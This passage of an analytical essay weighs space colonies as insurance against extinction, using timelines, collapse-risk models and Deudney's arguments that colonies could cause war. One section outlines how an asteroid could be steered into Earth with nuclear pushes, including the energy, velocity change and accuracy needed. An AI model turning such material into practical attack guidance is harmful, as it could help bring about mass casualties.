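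In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought would take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for a city on Mars. SpaceX can launch to the Moon every ten days and get there in two days, so its engineers could correct mistakes far more quickly than on Mars. Thirteen months earlier, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*, he had written that the company was "going straight to Mars" and called the Moon "a distraction".

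The change could bring permanent residence forward by years, but its effect on the readiness date is less clear. The Moon is poor in carbon and nitrogen, and Musk himself notes that fuel is relatively scarce there. Quick deliveries would also give a town less reason to make its own parts. Musk wants lunar factories to build AI satellites and launch them into deep space with an electric launcher called a mass driver. This could pay for a large town, but the town would depend on its customers.

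Musk gave his most detailed recent targets in an interview with Texas governor Greg Abbott, *Elon Musk’s Surprise Interview From Today* (2026). He hoped that thousands of people, perhaps tens of thousands, would have gone to the Moon within ten years, and thousands to Mars within ten or twelve. These numbers count everyone who makes the trip, including tourists. He said he wanted a self-sustaining lunar city but gave no date for its independence.

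Robots are supposed to go first. *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (Gioino, 2026) reports that SpaceX is aiming for uncrewed cargo flights to Mars as early as 2028, possibly carrying Optimus, the humanoid robot made by Tesla, Musk's car company. *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026) says the first materials will leave for both the Moon and Mars before the end of 2026, but also that shipments to Mars could begin within seven years.

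Sending robots ahead makes sense because people could then arrive at a base that already works. Turyshev calculates that a crew that waits to see whether the cargo works before leaving would arrive at least 2.9 years after the first cargo launch. The robots would have about 17 months on the surface before the next economical departure date. If they needed longer, the crew would arrive five years after the cargo left. If the cargo left in late 2028, a crew could therefore arrive in 2031, but only if the robots got almost everything right the first time.

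Jim Cantrell, who worked with Musk on his first rocket plans in 2001, told Fortune (2026) that the plan for lunar factories was "pure insanity" and that Musk would do it anyway.

### A billion shares and no deadline

When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in May 2026, its prospectus showed that Musk could receive a billion extra shares if he founded a city on Mars. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the award has 15 nearly equal parts, each tied to a stock market value, from $500 billion for the first to $7.5 trillion for the last. To receive any of them, Musk must also still work for SpaceX when its board certifies that the company has established "a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants".

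The terms set no deadline and don't require the colony to be self-sufficient, so a million people who would starve without ships from Earth would meet the condition. Musk has put the minimum population for a self-sustaining city at a million, which may be why the board chose that number.

The award increases Musk's control of the company even if nobody ever lives on Mars, because he can already vote the shares and each carries ten votes. It is therefore not a forecast that he will see such a city. In 2017 he guessed that a self-sustaining city would take 40 to 100 years from the first ship's departure. If that ship leaves in 2031, the city would be ready between 2071, the year he turns 100, and 2131.

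His estimates of when a colony could manage without Earth have become more optimistic, even though his first landing has slipped. The same guess, counted from the 2024 departure he once planned, meant 2064 at the earliest. "More than twenty years" from 2026 could mean the late 2040s. He may expect AI and robots to speed up the work. *Jusqu'à ce que l'on atteigne les limites naturelles* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he predicted that industry on the Moon and Mars would more than double every year until it reached natural limits.

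Others are far more doubtful. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, puts estimates of the Mars timeline at "multi-decades to never". She quotes the astrophysicist Paul Sutter, who compared Musk's schedule to announcing a camping trip for next weekend without buying any supplies. In June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave SpaceX less than a 20% chance of sending people to Mars by 2030. Even a much higher chance would be very weak evidence about when a colony could manage alone, because the forecast is only about a departure.

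### Government plans

The United States and China are both planning lunar bases. NASA intends to test its landing system in Earth orbit in 2027 (Artemis III) and to land two astronauts on the Moon for about a week in early 2028 (Artemis IV). A presidential order of December 2025 calls for the first parts of a permanent lunar outpost by 2030. China aims to land astronauts by 2030. With Russia and other partners, it plans a basic research station near the Moon's south pole by 2035 and a larger network by 2050.

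These would be research outposts supplied from Earth, much like the bases in Antarctica. They could still help a later colony by testing reactors, mining and life support. The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan, dating from 2017, for an inhabited settlement on Mars by 2117, but that is also a target date for people to be living there, not for the settlement to manage without Earth.

### What engineers would have to finish first

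Turyshev is much more cautious than Musk. He thinks small factories using local materials, habitats that can recover from breakdowns, and experiments with artificial gravity are credible goals for the next 10 to 20 years. Industry that can replace most of its own equipment would take several more decades. He concludes that nobody can yet say when an independent population could be fully established.

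His 10 to 20 years assume steady funding, regular flights and successful early tests. If the money arrives ten years late, so does everything else. His forecasts also depend on the destination:

- On the Moon, lasting outposts with supplies from Earth are plausible in 10 to 20 years.
- On Mars, a first expedition in that time is possible but optimistic, and permanent occupation would come decades later.
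- Crewed outposts on the moons of Jupiter and Saturn would need several decades of preparation.
- In the clouds of Venus, a permanent settlement has no defensible date.

He bases this on how ready the technology is on NASA's nine-level scale. Supplying crews in orbit is at level 9, meaning it works in regular use. Making oxygen on Mars has reached about level 7, a successful small demonstration in space. Robots that dig and build are at level 3 or 4 because they have worked mainly in laboratories, and rotating habitats are at 2 or 3. He does not rate an independent industry or a population that renews itself, because there is no complete system to rate.

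The table sorts the main published dates by the event they describe. Where someone gave a number of years, it counts from the date of the statement.

| Event | Who gave the date | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First landing, or return | NASA | Moon | 2028 |
| | China | Moon | by 2030 |
| | Musk, July 2026 | Mars | about 2031 |
| | Jiang and colleagues | Mars | 2038 (assumed) |
| | Turyshev | Mars | 2036–2046, if all goes well |
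| | Jiang and colleagues | Asteroid belt, Jupiter, Saturn | mid-2060s, mid-2070s, mid-2080s |
| Residence | United States | Moon | first parts by 2030 |
| | China and partners | Moon | basic station by 2035 |
| | Turyshev | Moon | 2036–2046 |
| | United Arab Emirates | Mars | 2117 |
| Readiness | Musk, February 2026 | Moon | before 2036, for a "self-growing" city |
| | Musk, February 2026 | Mars | after 2046 |
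| | Musk, 2017 | Mars | 40–100 years after the first ship |
| | Cannon and Britt | Mars | about a century, for food alone |
| | Turyshev | Anywhere | no date possible yet |

All the precise dates for when a colony could manage without Earth come from one man, who has a commercial interest because he sells the rockets. Of the figures given, only the one from Cannon and Britt's food study is based on a published calculation.

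### A rough earliest date

Turyshev proposes a better way to think about readiness, which is to list everything that has to happen and find the longest chain of steps that must follow one another:

readiness date ≥ starting date + length of the longest chain

Work on reactors and medicines can go on at the same time. But nobody can find out whether people raised on Mars have healthy children until some people have grown up there and had children.

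He doesn't fill in the numbers because too many are unknown, but it is still worth trying with generous assumptions. Suppose that animal breeding experiments start in 2030 and take the 10 to 20 years he expects, and that couples on Mars then start having children, who have children of their own 25 years later. Suppose also that early factories lead to a working base for 1,000 people in 10 to 20 years, and that the base then grows by 5% to 10% a year. According to Turyshev, growing tenfold takes 46 years at 5% and 23 years at 10%. Growing a thousandfold, to a million people, takes three times as long.

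| Chain of steps | Earliest finish |
|---|---|
| Animal experiments, then one generation raised on Mars | 2065–2075 |
| Early factories, then growth to 10,000 people | 2059–2092 |
| Early factories, then growth to a million people | 2105–2184 |
| Food for a million people, starting in 2031 | about 2131 |

A colony can't manage without Earth until the slowest chain of steps towards independence is complete. If 10,000 people are enough, that could happen between 2065 and 2092. If it needs a million, the range is 2131 to 2184. It would probably take longer, because this schedule allows no time for failed experiments, lost ships or cancelled budgets, and it assumes that a colony of the right size can make everything it needs.

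A colony could also manage without Earth earlier. Imported factories would speed up growth while Earth could still send them. If industry doubled every year, as Musk predicts, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years, and the two factory chains would be complete by the 2050s. The time needed to raise children would then be the main constraint, since robots can't shorten it. A colony might be able to raise healthy generations before anyone had proved that it could, in which case it would be ready sooner than the table suggests. But in 2050 its oldest native-born residents would be about ten, and nobody would yet know whether they could have healthy children.

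## How much protection does delay cost?

A colony provides no protection until it is finished. Turyshev's example assumes a 1% chance that everyone on Earth dies within a century, and a 90% chance that the colony survives. A colony that was ready immediately would reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.90 percentage points. If it took 30 years to become independent, and the hazard rate stayed the same every year, the reduction would be 0.63 points. Each decade of delay lowers the reduction by about 0.09 points.

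His general formula is

Δp = ∫ f(t) q(t) dt

Here f(t) is the chance per year that the disaster comes at time t, and q(t) is the chance that whatever colony exists by then survives. The integral adds up their product from now to the end of the period. q(t) is zero until a colony can survive alone. Turyshev also points out that a few years' warning is too short for a project that takes decades, so people can't wait for signs of trouble before they start building.

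### Collapse before the colony is ready

Turyshev's example covers only disasters that kill everyone. A smaller disaster could still stop the work, because an unfinished colony needs launch sites, factories and taxpayers on Earth. Any industrial collapse before the readiness date ends the programme, even if people later reverse the collapse. Once the colony is ready, it protects humanity's future only in a collapse that would otherwise be permanent.

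Let c be the hazard rate for collapse, r the share of collapses that people on Earth would never reverse, q the colony's conditional survival, T the number of years until it is ready and H the number of years under consideration. The chance of reaching year T without a collapse is exp(−cT). The chance that the first collapse comes between T and H is therefore exp(−cT) − exp(−cH), and the colony lowers the risk of a permanent collapse by

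B = q r (exp(−cT) − exp(−cH))

This example assumes a collapse risk of 0.5% a year over 200 years, with one collapse in ten being permanent and a 90% chance that the colony survives. With no colony, the chance that a first collapse happens in that period and is permanent is 6.3%. A colony ready in 50 years lowers that chance by 3.7 percentage points, and one ready in 150 years lowers it by 0.9 points. The table varies the collapse risk and keeps the other assumptions fixed.

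| Collapse risk per year | Ready now | Ready in 50 years | Ready in 100 years | Ready in 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 points | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.2% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 7.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 8.8 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

A higher risk of collapse makes a finished colony more valuable, but it can make a colony that is still decades away less valuable. If the risk is 2% a year, civilisation has only a 14% chance of lasting the century needed to finish a colony, so that colony is worth less than it would be at a risk of 0.2%. For a colony 50 years away, the benefit peaks at a risk of about 0.9% a year. Someone who expects collapse within a few decades therefore has little reason to rely on a colony that takes a century.

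The fixed period exaggerates how much protection is lost through delay. A colony that is ready in year 150 is counted as providing only 50 years of protection, although it would presumably still be there in year 201. If H has no limit, the benefits become 7.0 points for a colony ready in 50 years and 4.3 for one ready in 150. Each year of delay then reduces the remaining benefit by a fixed share, equal to c. This version is also flawed because it assumes that the colony never fails before it is needed.

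The least certain number is r, the fraction of collapses that are permanent. If Fred Hoyle was right that a fallen civilisation can never industrialise again, r is 1 and a colony ready in 50 years removes 37 percentage points of risk. If only one collapse in a hundred is permanent, the colony removes 0.37 percentage points. This hundredfold difference is much larger than the fourfold difference made by a century's delay in the 200-year case.

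The same survival formula gives a deadline for anyone who wants the chance of an earlier collapse to stay below some limit. For a limit of 10%, the colony has to be ready within 0.105 ÷ c years:

| Collapse risk per year | Time available | Ready by about |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 years | 2037 |
| 0.2% | 53 years | 2079 |
| 0.1% | 105 years | 2132 |

The first date is earlier than even Musk expects a self-sustaining city on Mars. The second is achievable with luck on the generous schedule that put a colony of 10,000 people between 2065 and 2092. If a colony needs a million people, it would be finished between 2131 and 2184 on the same schedule, only just meeting the third date. A colony that misses one of these dates could still be worthwhile, but there would be a greater than one-in-ten chance that the work would stop before it was any use.

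### When people recover and try again

The formula covers only the time up to the first collapse. But if nine in ten collapses are temporary, people would usually get another chance to found colonies. Sasha Cooper, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as Arepo, has built several models of this. Each is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them.

Suppose every industrial civilisation has a 50% chance of getting safely established in space, a 10% chance of going extinct and a 40% chance of collapsing and starting again. The chance of eventual success is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, because collapses only delay the outcome. Now suppose that every civilisation after the first has a 20% chance of success, a 20% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of another collapse. The chance of eventual success after the first collapse is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2),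 or 50%, so the overall chance falls to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 70%. How much a collapse lowers the chance of eventual success depends on how much worse the odds are for later civilisations.

Cooper's simple model has seven states: extinction, preindustrial, industrial, the present time of perils, later times of perils, multiplanetary and interstellar. *Update an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* defines a multiplanetary civilisation as one with at least two isolated, self-sustaining settlements, each able to found more if all the others disappeared. This is stricter than self-sufficiency, because a town could replace all its equipment without being able to build a second town. The goal is the interstellar state, which Cooper treats as safe.

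The more detailed models let prospects change with each collapse. Cooper expects coal to help the first civilisation that rebuilds, but probably not the ones after it. He also expects easily mined phosphorus for fertiliser to run short around the second or third. If so, humanity has a limited number of attempts, and a war that uses up resources is worse than a pandemic that leaves them intact. But a footnote to *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* mentions runs in which prospects improve slightly in a second or third time of perils, for example because the ruins serve as blueprints.

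These models also cover smaller setbacks. Cooper's example is an economic depression that sets progress back ten years when the risk of a catastrophic collapse is 0.2% a year. The delay lowers the chance of becoming multiplanetary before a collapse by about 2% of its value, so an 80% chance would fall to about 78.4%. If a collapse lowers the chance of eventual success by a fifth, the depression reduces humanity's long-term prospects by 0.4%. That loss is small compared with extinction, but depressions are much more common.

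Cooper later turned the models into two calculators, described in *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* (2024). The full version takes about 65 inputs. The yearly chance of each disaster or advance follows an S-shaped curve as technology improves, and the risks to a multiplanetary civilisation fall as it adds settlements. The table gives the chance of eventually becoming interstellar from each state. One column uses inputs from David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

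| Starting point | Simple model, Cooper's early estimate | Full model, pessimistic | Full model, Denkenberger | Full model, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 52% | 38% | 62% | 70% |
| Preindustrial, after a collapse | 23% | 22% | 45% | 59% |
| Industrial, after a collapse | 27% | 25% | 57% | 69% |
| Multiplanetary | 78% | 57% | 73% | 72% |

Becoming multiplanetary adds 19 points under the pessimistic inputs, which Cooper considers closer to the truth, and two under the optimistic ones. Under the optimistic inputs, people would nearly always recover from a fall to early industrial technology, so a colony would add little. Under the pessimistic inputs, a fall to preindustrial life is 44% as bad as extinction, because so many of the societies that fall that far never recover.

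Cooper also modelled a non-nuclear war between great powers, treating it only as lost progress. The loss is 0.73 points on the pessimistic inputs and 0.10 on the optimistic ones. Denkenberger's inputs give a loss of 0.12 points from the lost progress, but 0.75 if the war instead speeds up the development of dangerous technology.

Cooper says that the inputs are guesses. The calculators also don't treat AI separately, though Cooper expects that if AI brings either extinction or safety, it will do so quickly rather than pose a steady yearly risk. The calculators are most useful for finding out which assumptions two people disagree about. In both the calculators and the simpler formula, the difficulty of recovery affects the result more than almost anything else.

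The prospects for recovery after a collapse are bleaker in a more recent model. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for a thousand years each, 200 times per future. A society uses a fixed amount of resources every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, stays dormant for some decades, and restarts with a fraction of the original stock. Two futures never collapse, because their resource use and disaster risk are both zero. A third, with low values for both, avoids collapse in about two-thirds of runs, and the other seven collapse in every run.

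For a colony, the important number is how long each new spell of industry lasts. With no random disasters, it is

recovered share × original stock ÷ yearly use

In four of the seven futures that always collapse, the first society lasts 240 to 467 years, but a restarted one would run out of resources after 24 to 53 years, too soon to complete a colony that takes a century. In two others, restarted societies last well over 200 years, which might be long enough. In the seventh, random disasters usually end a restarted society early.

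If the first four are realistic, only the present civilisation has a good chance, even though its successors never collapse permanently. But Blanco and colleagues chose the values to fit a story about each future rather than basing them on observation. They find that resource use and the share recovered after a collapse usually matter more than outside hazards, but this is partly because they set the hazard to zero in three of the seven futures. They also assume that resources never renew while a society is active, which is reasonable for coal but not for sunlight or scrap steel.

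### If the danger rises or falls

The calculations so far have used a constant hazard rate for simplicity, but the real rate probably changes over time. The table relaxes that assumption and keeps the others from the 200-year case, with every row starting at 0.5% a year.

| Collapse risk | Ready in 50 years | Ready in 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 2% of its value each year | 0.6 points | 0.06 |
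| Stays constant | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Rises by 1% of its value each year | 6.1 | 1.2 |

A late colony will protect against very little if the danger is fading. If the danger is growing, a late colony still provides some protection, but civilisation has only an 18% chance of surviving 150 years to complete it.

Technology is one reason for the rate to change, and faster progress could change it in either direction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a hazard that depends only on A, the level of technology. The total risk is then

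∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

where δ(A) is the hazard at each level and dA/dt is the speed of progress. Moving faster means less time at each dangerous level. If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.5% a year, spending 100 years in it gives a 39% chance of catastrophe, and spending 50 years gives 22%. The yearly risk may rise for a while as progress speeds up, but the total still falls, provided that the later levels are safe enough for survival to be possible at all. Stopping at a dangerous level makes catastrophe certain in the end.

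This also makes a setback worse than the loss of years alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of biotechnology again. If the world repeated that century often enough, it would probably not survive every time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to expect the later levels to be safer. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The hazard could then rise and later fall, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve in economics for pollution. In their revised paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

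Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about technology as a whole. A colony programme would speed up only some technologies, such as heavy rockets, reactors and sealed farms, and in that case the result can reverse. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. Faster progress also doesn't reduce the risk if the danger comes from each invention rather than from the time between inventions. If ten inventions each carry a 5% chance of disaster, the total is about 40% whether they take a decade or a century. Moving faster would then reduce only the risks that accumulate over time, which probably include nuclear war.

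### What hurrying could cost

Getting the colony ready in 50 years instead of 100 raises its benefit in the 200-year case from 2.1 to 3.7 points. This assumes the faster colony is just as likely to survive alone. If hurrying lowers that chance from 0.9 to about 0.52, the whole gain disappears.

A drop of that size is easy to imagine. The quickest way to build a large population is to send people out with imported equipment, but that leaves the colony without the factories it needs when imports stop. A hurried programme would also have less time to find out whether children who grow up on Mars can have healthy children of their own. The colony could therefore look complete on its official readiness date and still fail 30 years later.

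Hurrying might also make a collapse on Earth more likely, for example by worsening a rivalry between great powers. In the 200-year case, hurrying would have to raise the annual risk of collapse from 0.5% to about 0.97% for all 50 years of construction to cancel the gain from finishing early.

That margin counts only permanent collapses. At the break-even point, the chance of a collapse, permanent or not, during those 50 years has risen from 22% to 38%. Most of those collapses would eventually reverse, so they hardly affect the long-term calculation, but each would kill a great many people. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of humanity could be indifferent between the two programmes, but almost anyone who expected to live through the next 50 years would prefer the slower one.

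### A colony that can last a few years

So far we have assumed that the colony is useless until the day it becomes fully independent. A real colony would improve gradually, and might offer some protection before it could survive permanently without Earth. A comment on *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that the colony would only need to outlast a nuclear winter, as with a pandemic, before its people could return to Earth.

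A Martian town that made 90% of its own water filters and stored a year's supply would have enough to last about a decade without imports. The worst of a nuclear winter on Earth would pass in about that time, so the town would be about ready to get through one if everything else it needed lasted as long. Making filters without any imports would be far harder.

The return journey is the difficult part. The colonists would need working ships and fuel, and would have to land without help from the ground. They would then have to farm in Earth's full gravity after years in weaker gravity. From Mars, waiting for a fuel-efficient departure and making the voyage could take nearly three years. The Moon is only three days away, which makes it a poor quarantine but a better place to return from. Its colonists could also see for themselves whether Earth's skies had cleared.

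If Earth's industry collapsed but people survived, the colony might instead hold out until supplies resumed. If such interruptions lasted 20 years on average and followed an exponential distribution, in which short ones are the most common, a colony able to last five years without supplies would survive 22% of them. Ten years of reserves would be enough in 39% of cases, and forty years in 86%. The 20-year average is a guess, and a collapse that took centuries to reverse would outlast any of these reserves. The colonists would then have to return to Earth or die. If they returned in time, they would bring engineers and tools that the survivors on Earth badly needed.

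In the 200-year case, suppose a colony becomes partly independent in year 50 and fully independent in year 100. While partly independent, it has a 0.2 chance of carrying humanity through a collapse that would otherwise be permanent. This early protection raises the total benefit from 2.1 to 2.5 points, as much as reaching full independence 12 years sooner would.

Reserves would also protect the programme from disasters well short of collapse. A depression or a war might stop flights for five years. A colony with five years of stores would lose only those years of growth. Without them, its people would have to leave or die, and the builders would have to start again with an empty base, which would delay readiness by decades.

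## Could colonies make catastrophe more likely?

A colony can protect humanity from a catastrophe on Earth only if it can survive without Earth, but that independence would also let it defy Earth. The political scientist Daniel Deudney bases much of his case on this point in *Dark Skies* (2020), where he argues that settling the solar system is more likely to end humanity than to save it. He wants people to give up large-scale settlement for at least a few centuries, and perhaps permanently. He does not object to weather satellites or to a space programme that serves arms control.

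Deudney describes six dangers. *Not so dark skies*, a critical reply in The Space Review by the settlement advocate Al Globus, gives them plainer names. The last column of the table is a rough judgement, not Deudney's.

| Danger | How it would arise | When it could begin |
|---|---|---|
| War | Settlements live far apart, in very different conditions, with no government over them all | Once colonies are independent |
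| Asteroid attack | People learn to steer asteroids, and someone aims one at Earth | During construction |
| Loss of restraint | Military tension with settlements makes nations abandon treaties on weapons and other dangerous technology | During construction |
| Stronger hierarchies | Threats from space push Earth towards a single government, which could become totalitarian | During construction, if one power controls orbit |
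| New species | Evolution and genetic engineering change settlers until they feel little for people on Earth | After many generations |
| Unknown dangers | More groups invent more things, and some go wrong | At any time |

He thinks gravity would make Earth the weaker side in a war with Mars. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth takes about five times as much energy as lifting one clear of Mars, so Martians would need less energy to attack Earth than Earth would need to attack them.

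Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, points out a gap in Deudney's argument. Wars usually leave a winner, so it is unclear why fighting between worlds would kill everyone. If a Mars colony destroyed Earth and survived, humanity would not be extinct, but billions of people would have died in a war that could not have happened without the colony. A colony could therefore raise the risk of collapse on Earth while lowering the risk of extinction. Globus objects more broadly that Deudney gives no numbers and never compares his dangers with those of a future without settlements.

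### Rockets, territory and haste

Some of these dangers could appear long before any colony was ready, so they would add to the risk inside the window of peril.

Deudney counts intercontinental missiles as space technology because they fly through space, and so blames spaceflight for part of the nuclear danger. Globus compares this to blaming the car industry for tanks. Whoever is right, cancelling a Mars colony would not remove any existing missiles. It matters more whether the rockets built for a colony would lead to new weapons.

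Colonies could make catastrophe more likely, although heavy objects dropped from orbit would make poor weapons. A 100-tonne load of metal in low orbit carries the energy of about 0.7 kilotons of TNT, a twentieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Nuclear warheads in orbit would be far more destructive, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids them. Roy (2020) notes in *Dark Skies*, a review of Deudney's book, that a nation with unchallenged military control of Earth orbit could dictate terms to all the others.

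Skran (2024), in *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, replies for the National Space Society, an American group that campaigns for settlement. He says one power could gain that control only if every other power did nothing to stop it, which he does not find credible. But SpaceX alone has recently launched well over half of all the mass that reaches orbit. Commercial dominance is far from military control, but SpaceX's lead shows how far ahead one company can get. If rival countries develop comparable rockets soon, Skran's assumption will look much safer.

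The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith worry more about conflict over land. In their 2023 book *A City on Mars*, they argue that space law is too vague for a rush of settlers. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars nations from claiming territory on the Moon or Mars, but it lets them use what they find and does not say how far they can keep others away from a site. Good sites are scarce, and the United States and China both want bases near the Moon's south pole, where sunlit ridges lie close to ice. Both countries have nuclear weapons. The Weinersmiths would rather wait for better technology and firmer international rules, then settle on a large scale.

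Skran thinks that waiting for world peace is the greater risk. He argues that humanity dies whatever it does if a catastrophe comes very soon, and that even slow settlers succeed if it comes very late. The pace of settlement matters only between these extremes, where a faster programme has the advantage, so he concludes that people should push as hard as they can.

Hurrying to build colonies helps only if it does not itself bring the catastrophe forward, and the Weinersmiths fear that it would. In the earlier 200-year example, finishing in 50 years instead of 100 was worthwhile unless the hurry nearly doubled the annual risk of collapse. A dispute over one lunar ridge probably would not raise the risk that much, but a general breakdown in relations between nuclear powers might.

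The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Neither promises a backup soon, since even Skran expects a truly self-supporting civilisation in space to take centuries. They disagree about whether the technology will arrive if nobody pushes for it, and whether rules can develop alongside settlement. Skran suggests that the American-led and Chinese-led groups could split the Moon in half and agree on the size of the zone around each base. How the two groups behave when they first want the same site will be better evidence of whether such rules can develop than anything now available. Bleddyn Bowen, in another review of Deudney's book, doubts that cooperation in space does much to improve relations on Earth and thinks it mostly reflects them.

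### Does a second home make people careless with the first?

If people believe that Mars will save them, they may do less to protect Earth. That would be especially harmful during construction, because people could become careless decades before the colony offered any protection. If this raised the risk of collapse from 0.5% to 0.55% a year during 50 years of construction, the chance of a collapse in that time would rise by about two percentage points.

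The evidence that this happens is thin. The Space Review quotes the writer Adam Becker, who once believed that "going to space would fix everything" and later gave up the idea. That is one person's memory and concerns hope for space in general, not a refuge. Carl Sagan is a counterexample, since he argued for settlements and also spent years warning the public about nuclear winter.

Globus thinks settlement could even reduce the risk, because some astronauts come back from orbit valuing Earth and the unity of its people much more. But astronauts are a few hundred carefully chosen people, and most of humanity would never go to space.

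Researchers could test whether the prospect of a colony makes people less willing to prevent catastrophe. They could tell one random group that a self-sufficient colony is likely by 2070 and another that it is centuries away, then ask both how much they would pay to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Similar experiments on artificially cooling the climate, which might also make people complacent, have given mixed results. Even a clear result would not show how governments, which control most of the money, behave.

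### Steering an asteroid

The ability to move asteroids could become dangerous both before and after a colony is ready. Anyone who can turn a dangerous asteroid away from Earth has much of what they need to turn a harmless one towards it. Sagan and Ostro (1994) explained this problem, which later writers call the deflection dilemma, in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*.

One study considered steering an asteroid towards Earth with a series of nuclear explosions beside it, with a check on its orbit after each one. The explosions would have to be small, because a single shove that changed the asteroid's velocity by more than about a metre a second would break it up. In the study's example, a calculated total of about 60 megatons could put the asteroid 1991 OA on course to hit Earth in 2070. An impact by an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would release around 100,000 megatons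 and probably kill more than a billion people.

At the time, astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids roughly a kilometre across that crossed Earth's orbit. Only about one of these a century would pass close enough for someone to steer it into Earth. If all 2,000 or so were catalogued, an attacker might have to wait only a few years for a suitable one.

Sagan and Ostro estimated the natural risk of a civilisation-wrecking impact at one in a few thousand per century. If misuse of a deflection system is more likely than that, building one early makes people less safe. They therefore wanted astronomers to find the asteroids first, and engineers to build a deflection system only once an asteroid was on its way. There would probably be decades of warning, except for comets from the outer solar system.

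The case for waiting has become stronger now that surveys have ruled out most of the danger from large asteroids this century. NASA nevertheless tested deflection in 2022 by crashing its DART spacecraft into a 160-metre asteroid, which changed the asteroid's speed by a few millimetres a second. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would weigh about 800 times as much.

Aiming is also harder than deflecting. A change in speed of Δv along the orbit moves an asteroid, after a time t, by roughly

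distance = 3 × Δv × t

Changing an asteroid's speed by about 0.7 centimetres a second moves it by the radius of Earth in ten years. That is enough to turn a direct hit into a miss, and pushing too hard does no harm unless the asteroid breaks up. An attacker who starts with an asteroid that would miss Earth by a million kilometres has to change its speed by about a metre a second, about 150 times as much. The push also has to be accurate to within about 0.6%, or the asteroid will still miss.

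*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis by the donor-advisory organisation Founders Pledge, argues that an asteroid weapon would be slow, easy to see and usable only once. Attackers could correct the asteroid's course along the way, but defenders could deflect it again. Attackers living on Earth would also have to endure the ruined climate. Governments have better weapons, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would find an engineered disease much cheaper.

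These are good reasons to think that an asteroid attack is very unlikely while everyone still lives on Earth. Founders Pledge accepts that a settled solar system would be more dangerous. People on Mars would not suffer from the dust raised by an impact on Earth, and an industry that moved asteroids every day would have the tools and experience to carry out an attack.

Globus doubts that miners will move whole asteroids, because he expects them to take a factory to the asteroid and send home only the refined metal. If he is right, settlement would add little to the danger. If miners do move whole asteroids, several countries would need to track them independently so that one corrupt official could not hide a change of course.

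### War between Earth and its colonies

Deudney expects space to be violent because he thinks settlements could do one another enormous damage and no authority would exist to stop them. Skran answers that distance would make everyone safer. Missiles can destroy a city on Earth in about half an hour, but an attack from Mars on settlements near Saturn would take at least months, giving the defenders time to prepare or move. A nuclear explosion in a vacuum also has no blast wave and cannot cause a nuclear winter. Skran accepts that an attacker could destroy a couple of settlements, but argues that it could not destroy thousands at once without any of them hitting back.

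That defence would not help the first colony, because the thousands of colonies Skran describes might be centuries away. Until then, a single colony in conflict with Earth would depend on a few airtight buildings and perhaps one power station.

Rendall, who defended isolated settlements in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that distance removes the motive for war as well as the means. Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight because they have almost nothing to do with each other. According to one theory, South American countries have fought so few wars because barriers such as the Amazon gave them little to fight about.

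Skran relies partly on the opposite reason, that trade will discourage war. He expects settlements to trade for a very long time because no place has everything it needs. A colony that could live without Earth would have less to lose by fighting it, while one that traded heavily would still have things to quarrel over. Both theories have some support on Earth, but they cannot both apply fully to the same colony.

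In reply to the argument from distance, Deudney says that until weapons get faster, "solar space will be like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs", and he expects giant lasers to overcome the distances within the inner solar system. Rendall asked whether such lasers are possible, and a commenter cited an estimate that they would be useful only out to about one light-second, a little less than the distance to the Moon.

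The main limit is that light spreads out. The width of the spot is roughly

2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ mirror width

An infrared laser with a wavelength of one micrometre and a 10-metre mirror makes a spot about 70 metres wide at a distance of one light-second. At Mars's closest approach to Earth, the spot would be 13 kilometres wide and the beam about 33,000 times weaker per square metre. A mirror a kilometre wide would narrow the spot to about 130 metres, but the other side would probably see it being built. Physics therefore does not rule out Deudney's weapon, but it makes a surprise attack difficult.

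The effect on governments is harder to judge. Deudney thinks a threat from space could push Earth into a world dictatorship. Globus replies that the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany faced no greater threat from outside than Britain or France did, so threats alone do not produce dictatorships. This is a fair objection to the claim that dictatorship is inevitable, but four countries are too few to show that threats have no effect. Skran concedes that small settlements will need something like a captain and crew, with tight limits on freedom. He would give everyone an absolute right to leave and passage to somewhere else.

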